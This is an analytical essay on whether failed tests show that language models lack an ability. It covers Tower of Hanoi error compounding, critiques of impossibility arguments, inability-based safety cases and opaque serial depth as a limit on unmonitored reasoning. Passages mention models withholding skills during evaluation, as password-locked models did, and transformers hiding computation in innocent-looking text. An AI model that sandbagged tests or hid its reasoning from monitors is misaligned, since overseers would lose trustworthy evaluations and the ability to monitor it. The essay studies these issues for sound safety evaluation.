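With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three, voting selects the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the run is about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of finishing without an error would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The errors were not fully independent, and one position took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

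People supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the result doesn't show that the model could plan the solution. (According to Meyerson and colleagues, the strategy is the one that models most often suggest themselves.) The result does show that a small model can make the individual moves of a twenty-disk puzzle. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. It should have risen if the models had some deeper inability to solve large puzzles.

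### Telling slips from inability

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a newer study that uses nine puzzles, still mixes the two explanations for the Hanoi collapse, compounding errors and a limited capacity for tracking the puzzle's state. These explanations make different predictions, which an evaluator can test.

| Test | If small errors compound | If the model can't handle large puzzles |
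|---|---|---|
| Ask for one move from positions in small and large puzzles | nearly always right at every size | worse as the puzzle grows |
| Ask about the same position many times and take a vote | voting removes most errors | the same wrong move keeps winning |
| Start a ten-disk puzzle 31 moves from the end | about as good as with five disks | about as bad as a full ten-disk puzzle |
| Compare the first mistake across many tries | scattered over the solution | often at the same kind of move |

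Meyerson and colleagues' results on the first two tests support compounding errors as the explanation, at least when the prompt contains the strategy. *LEAD* (2026), a study of the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, records each chosen move separately from the resulting position to distinguish bad decisions from errors in tracking the position.

Even if a test clearly showed that a model could not solve the Tower of Hanoi, the result would apply only to that model under the tested conditions. The rule for choosing the next move is simple, and a model that writes out each position has to make only a small change at each step. No theorem shows that transformers cannot do this with eight disks.

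### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, cite the Apple team's Hanoi results in support of a mathematical claim. They argue that language models can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, and that agents, which use a model to act over many steps, can't either. The paper attracted little attention until Wired covered it. It then reached a wide audience through articles such as Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The argument has four steps:

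1. A model of width *d* does about *N*²·*d* operations on a text of *N* tokens, whatever the text means.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, some problems need more time than that.
3. If a prompt contains such a problem, the model can't solve it correctly, except by accident.
4. An agent depends on the same model, so it has the same limit. So does a second agent that checks the first one's work.

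A pass does a fixed amount of computation for a given length, as the first step claims, but the formula *N*²·*d* gives too low a figure for short texts. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when Llama-3.2-3B processed any text of 17 tokens. The model's width, *d*, is about 3,000, so *N*²·*d* is less than a million. Nearly all the operations came from multiplying vectors by the model's weights, and that work grows in proportion to *N*.

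The theorem in the second step is sound. Its proof uses a diagonal argument, which constructs a problem by running each fast program on a description of itself and making the opposite of its output the correct answer. Every fast program therefore gets at least one input wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that impossibility results based on diagonal arguments need careful discussion before anyone draws practical conclusions from them. These results guarantee that errors exist, but an error on one contrived input may never matter.

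Sikka and Sikka's own examples mostly fail to show that a task exceeds the limit:

- Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. But the matrices contain 2*n*² numbers, so *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³. For *n* = 100, that is 400 million against 1 million.
- Listing every string of *k* tokens from a set of *n* does take exponentially long, because the answer is exponentially long. They add that a model can't say how many such strings there are either, but the answer is just *nᵏ*, which takes a few multiplications.
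- To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare. An exact method from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps.

A narrower version of the argument holds for a single pass. If a problem provably needs much more than *N*² time, a fixed model that must answer in one pass gets some inputs wrong. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and it applies to generalised chess, which is played on boards of any size. The number of operations is often not the tightest constraint, though. The five-cup task takes only about *N* steps, far below *N*²·*d*, but is probably still too hard for a model with a fixed number of layers.

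### From one pass to a whole agent

The third step does not account for the new pass a model makes for every token it writes. At Llama's measured rate of about 6.4 billion operations per token, writing 10,000 tokens adds roughly 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many as reading the 17-token prompt takes. In theory, transformers that write intermediate tokens can carry out any computation they have enough room for.

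Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning tokens help. The first is that each pass still has the same limit. This matters only if a single step of the solution is too large for one pass, and a long computation can usually be broken into small steps, as the twenty-disk Hanoi run was. The second is that token budgets are too small for many tasks. This is true of tasks that need exponential time, but ordinary computers also lack the resources for those tasks.

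The fourth step fails for a similar reason. An agent that writes and runs a program can use far more computation than the model alone. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than one, and Futurism reports that Vishal Sikka told Wired that components built around a model can overcome its limits. An agent is a model with such components. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* argues that engineering raises the limit without removing it, but the time hierarchy theorem applies to every computer, including the formal verification engines that the article recommends.

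Checking a solution can also be easier than finding one. Proving that a route is the shortest may be laborious, but confirming that a list of Hanoi moves is legal takes only a quick check of each move. Finding a formal proof may take years, but a proof checker such as Lean only has to go through it line by line, and Lean is an ordinary program that doesn't share a language model's weaknesses.

In 2026, AI systems used this division of labour on problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, along with a Lean version. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving any problem in NP. In November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence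 proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that this proof also has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

These proofs contradict the claim that agents can't do difficult work or have it reliably checked. They are consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, because the theorem concerns problems with infinitely many inputs and a conjecture is a single statement. They are weaker evidence about how reliable agents are at everyday tasks. A system that searches for a proof can fail thousands of times and still succeed, because Lean rejects the failed attempts. An agent that books a flight or files a tax return often has no such checker,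 and its error rate has to be measured.

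## From a failed test to a claim of incapacity: the argument premise by premise

A theorem can turn a model's failure into proof of incapacity only if five premises are true:

1. The network in the theorem matches the real one in every respect that the proof uses.
2. The tested inputs are longer than the length at which the theorem guarantees an error.
3. The test includes the inputs on which the theorem guarantees that error.
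4. The model can't write more tokens or use more tools than the theorem allows.
5. Any conjecture that the proof relies on is true.

If one of them is false, the model may still be incapable, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

### A miscounted row and a missing document

Gemma 3 27B first miscounted at a row of 27 items. The theorem that might explain this error is that no network with fixed precision can count exactly at every length in a single pass. In retrieval, a small model trained by Gollapudi and colleagues found the right document among 10,000 only 0.2% of the time on one set of queries. The possible explanation here is Veličković and colleagues' proof that, with fixed weights, every softmax head eventually spreads its attention thinly as the input grows.

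| Premise | Miscounting 27 items | Missing one document among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The network matches | yes, its precision is fixed | only partly, because the theorem is about attention weights, not answers |
| The inputs are long enough | no | unknown |
| The test includes the hard cases | roughly, since the related proof about repeated tokens uses such rows | yes, the theorem covers every long input |
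| No further tokens or tools | true only of immediate answers | true only without a search tool |
| Any conjecture is true | none needed | none needed |

The counting argument fails on length, since even a single 16-bit number can keep all counts up to 190 apart.

The retrieval argument is better, because dilution probably did contribute to the failure. But a small weight can be enough to retrieve an item, and changing the attention raised the score a hundredfold. The theorem helps explain the low score, but it doesn't show that such a network can't do better.

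Tokens and tools need the most care because people change them without changing the model. Carro and colleagues list them under a system's operational context, separately from its identity, and a claim of incapacity must state both the context and the identity. The limit on composing permutations of five objects depends on a conjecture, and a conjecture can fail after decades of use, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did when AI models disproved it in October 2026.

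Sometimes all five premises hold. One example is a model with a fixed-size memory that has to read a random string once and then copy it, when the string is too long for it to store. The proof covers any network with a memory of that size, gives the length at which copying fails, applies to nearly all inputs and doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Writing extra tokens can't recover information the model has already lost. Another example is writing out a thirteen-disk Tower of Hanoi solution under a cap of 64,000 tokens, although a higher cap removes that limit.

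Guo's thesis goes much further. Its abstract claims that the ceiling on reasoning depth holds for fine-tuning with any number of examples and any loss function, and that the small gains from fine-tuning rule out the main alternative explanation. But the measured horizon is the depth at which average accuracy reaches 50%, and nothing guarantees an error at that depth. The thesis also reports an unconditional limit on computing powers in modular arithmetic, which applies to constant-depth circuits whose special gates count modulo a prime. Such circuits provably can't compute majority, which one transformer layer can, so the limit does not carry over to transformers.

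### What it means for a model to have an ability

When no theorem applies, whether a failed test shows incapacity depends on the test and on what one means by an ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they do so because they control their hands poorly. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which shows that they know something about gravity.

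Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers it safer to conclude from such a test that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. By this standard, Dai and Fan's rows of letters are better evidence than the question about "strawberry", because each letter in the rows has its own token and models still miscount.

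Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's competence:

- The test may make extra demands. When models did badly on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, some researchers concluded that they couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly.
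- The model may get too little computation. One experimental model repeats its layers a variable number of times before it answers. One question described someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repeats the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more repeats it correctly favoured "glow sticks".
- Another process inside the network may interfere. Small transformers can learn a general method for modular addition and still fail on new sums until they lose the answers that they had memorised earlier.

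The puzzle example shows that counting can be the ability under test or an obstacle to testing another one. Millière and Rathkopf's treatment of computation is more contentious. They count the limits of a single forward pass as an obstacle, so a model that can compose 10,000 permutations only by writing out the steps still has the competence. That makes sense for a system that people normally run with written reasoning. But they define competence by what a system can do under ideal conditions, and if those conditions include unlimited tokens, a model's architecture rules out almost no competence.

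Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that evaluators can apply. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The model is the function that its weights compute, while prompts, tokenizers and sampling are background conditions. A model "tries" to do a task when doing that task is the best explanation of its output, which does not require intention.

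They test whether a model is trying by changing the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model that answers 57 because it is following an instruction to give that answer to every question fails this test. Evaluators discard answers that are not attempts and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

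Harding and Sharadin suggest that elicitation with worked examples in a prompt mostly gets a model to try the right task, while written reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

The definition gives an odd result when applied to counting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered 500 or 1,000 for rows beyond its limit. If adding a letter leaves such an answer unchanged, the model wasn't trying to count, so the evaluator discards the answer and is left with a model that counts correctly whenever it tries. Gemini 3.7 Flash often answered exactly 100 too low. Those answers did follow the length of the row, so they count as failed attempts, and Gemini gets the worse verdict even though it kept more of the count. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this problem by warning against relying on the test when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. An evaluator should report that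 range along with the success rate.

Harding and Sharadin's definition also requires only one set of conditions under which the model succeeds. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires good average performance that survives small changes to the wording. The frontier model that counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs is able to count 50 letters by the first definition, but arguably not by the second. The definitions differ only over what "able" means. One working separator is enough to show that the weights contain the skill, but the stricter definition is more useful to someone who needs a dependable counter.

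### An ability that nobody can draw out

Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that it seems wrong to say this model can write hate speech, and they consider also requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model. For a language model, availability would depend on how probable the relevant text is.

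A stronger objection is that an ability nobody can draw out has no practical meaning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) comes close to this view. It sorts tasks by a model's probability of success within a computing budget and treats a near-zero probability as "statistical impossibility".

The objection is correct for someone choosing a tool for today's work, because a model that no available method can get to do a job is useless for that job, whatever its weights contain. But the failure depends on the methods as well as the model, and methods improve. If a developer publishes the model's weights, later users have unlimited time to find a better method.

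Evaluators also do not always have the best method for eliciting a skill. A model could withhold a skill during tests, much as the password-locked models did, and use it afterwards.

Very small probabilities can matter too. A success rate of one in a million looks like incapacity in any ordinary test. But over ten million independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.995%, and if a program can recognise the success, the only drawback of the low rate is the computing time needed.

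### How much repeated failure should change one's mind

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because unstable output, ambiguous wording or a parsing error can cause a failure even when the model has the capability being tested. Several failures under different conditions are stronger evidence, and probability theory can be used to work out how much stronger.

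Let π be the probability, before any test, that the model is incapable. Suppose each elicitation method would reveal an existing skill with probability *s*, and that an incapable model always fails. If the methods are independent, then after *k* failures

$$P(\text{incapable})=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-s)^k}.$$

If a model is equally likely to have or lack a skill, and each test method reveals an existing skill half the time, one failure raises the probability of incapacity from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. Four independent failures raise it to 94%.

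The result depends heavily on the prior probability of incapacity, π. If similar models can usually do the task, so that π is only 10%, four failures raise the probability of incapacity to 64%.

Independence between methods matters even more. Suppose there are a quarter of existing skills that no method on the evaluator's list can reveal, and each method reveals the remaining skills two-thirds of the time. Each method still reveals half of all existing skills, but repeated failure is now much weaker evidence that a skill is absent.

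| Relation between the methods | 1 failure | 4 failures | 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| A quarter of existing skills are beyond all of them | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| They always succeed or fail together | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Real methods can often fail for the same reason. Four rewordings of a prompt, for example, all leave the tokenizer's chunks intact. In Zhang and colleagues' test on longer strings, only a combination of two different changes helped much. An evaluator therefore gains more from trying one very different method, such as fine-tuning, than ten more prompts.

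How much a theorem raises the probability that a model is incapable depends on how likely its premises are to hold. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five premises, independently, should be only 33% sure that all of them hold. If they all hold, the model is certainly incapable. If any is false, suppose the model is equally likely to be capable or incapable. The probability of incapacity before testing is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or 66%. One failed test raises it to 80%, and four independent failures raise it to 97%.

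When we know a premise is false, as in the case where Gemma miscounted 27 items, the theorem does not change the starting odds, which are even.

### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

These calculations matter most when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In its simplest form, it argues that the model is unable to cause a particular harm even if its users, or the model itself, try. Such an inability argument usually has these steps:

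1. List the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
2. For each one, find a task that the model would have to do.
3. Choose a test that is easier than the real task, so that failing the test implies failing the task.
4. Show that the model fails the test despite serious efforts at elicitation.
5. Argue that nobody with access to the model will do much better while it is in use.

Developers have begun to give up such arguments for some harms. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so, and it ruled out the need for its next higher level of protection. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent for biological and chemical harm, though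 it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that much help. Both companies acted because they couldn't show that their systems lacked the ability.

An inability argument is hard to make because it has to cover every route to the harm. If there are ten independent routes, and the evidence for each gives a 94% probability that the model cannot carry it out, the probability that the model cannot carry out any of them is 54%.

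The tests must also separate refusal from inability. Harding and Sharadin point out that safety training mostly makes a model less likely to try a harmful task, and has little effect on its chance of success when it does try. Their protocol would discard refusals and would treat a model behind a perfect content filter as still having the ability, even though the filtered product lacks it. A safety case that depends on the filter no longer holds if someone steals the weights.

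A user may also do the part that the model can't. Suppose a task has three steps, and the model's chances of success on them are 10%, 90% and 90%. It completes the task 8% of the time on its own, but 81% of the time if a person supplies the first step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in multimodal models, measures this difference by testing each task with prerequisites that are missing, correct or deliberately wrong. The score with correct prerequisites is the relevant one for a safety case about misuse by experts.

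### Opaque serial depth

Elicitation can always miss a capability, so an argument based on the model's architecture is attractive. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a measure for such an argument. Because a transformer can return results to its early layers only by writing tokens, a long chain of dependent steps should leave a written trace that people or software can monitor.

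Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. To calculate it, one describes the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, marks the readable points, and finds the longest path between them. For example, adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* successive steps.

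A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output takes 9 steps to compute. The first layer multiplies and applies its activation function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The true depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same job. That circuit is usually too hard to find, but any circuit that does the job gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Their software calculates bounds in a few seconds, but its values are about 28% higher.

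Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\right).$$

With the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, this depth is 126 × (56 + 17 + 17), or 11,340. Doubling the width would add only 504. A model that fed its internal vectors back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, instead of writing tokens, would have a depth of about 11 million.

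The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over many rounds, and some of the information it passes between rounds isn't ordinary text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts DiffusionGemma's depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if that information counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

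Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such questions before training begins. They count an output as readable if its tokens got their meaning from pretraining on human-made material, and if nobody later adds other kinds of output or repurposes the tokens to carry a different kind of data. The output still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the model's written reasoning illegible. They accept this weakness because developers can calculate the measure in advance, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests.

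OpenAI has already made a claim of this kind. After reports that its Astra model might repeat its layers, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, though the cause is unclear.

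The measure is useful in an inability argument because an upper bound holds for every setting of the weights, so no prompt or fine-tuning run can overturn it unless someone changes the architecture. But the argument also needs a minimum depth for the task, which is missing. A depth of 11,340 rules out a hidden plan only if the plan needs a longer chain of steps, and proofs that a task needs a certain depth mostly rest on conjectures and describe what happens as inputs grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a planning problem that shallow circuits can't solve at every size if widely held conjectures are true, but this doesn't show how much depth a particular plan of, say, fifty steps needs. Many long chains can also be shortened by doing steps in parallel, as when 45 layers compose 1,024 permutations.

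The bound also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the written trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in theory hide computation in innocent-looking text. Opaque serial depth is therefore more useful for comparing architectures and deciding how far to rely on monitoring than for proving that a model can't do something.

### Exact limits and approximate harm

The limits on exact counting are even less useful for an inability argument. They guarantee only that a network gets at least one input wrong, which is true even of a network that miscounts one sequence in a billion. An inability argument has to show that the model fails on practically every harmful attempt.

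Most dangerous skills also tolerate errors. A fraudulent email works just as well with 103 words as with the requested 100. If an attack program works only 1% of the time, an attacker who can see whether it worked has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent tries. If an attack does require an exact count, the model can call a program to do the counting.

Counting tests might still help predict dangerous skills, since Dai and Fan found that counting capacity correlates with the length of the tasks models can complete. Such a prediction would rest on the correlation across models, not on the theorems.

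Some harmful projects need a long series of exact steps, and a high error rate offers some protection against them. This protection is fragile, though, because outside software can correct errors as they arise, as voting did in the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi run.
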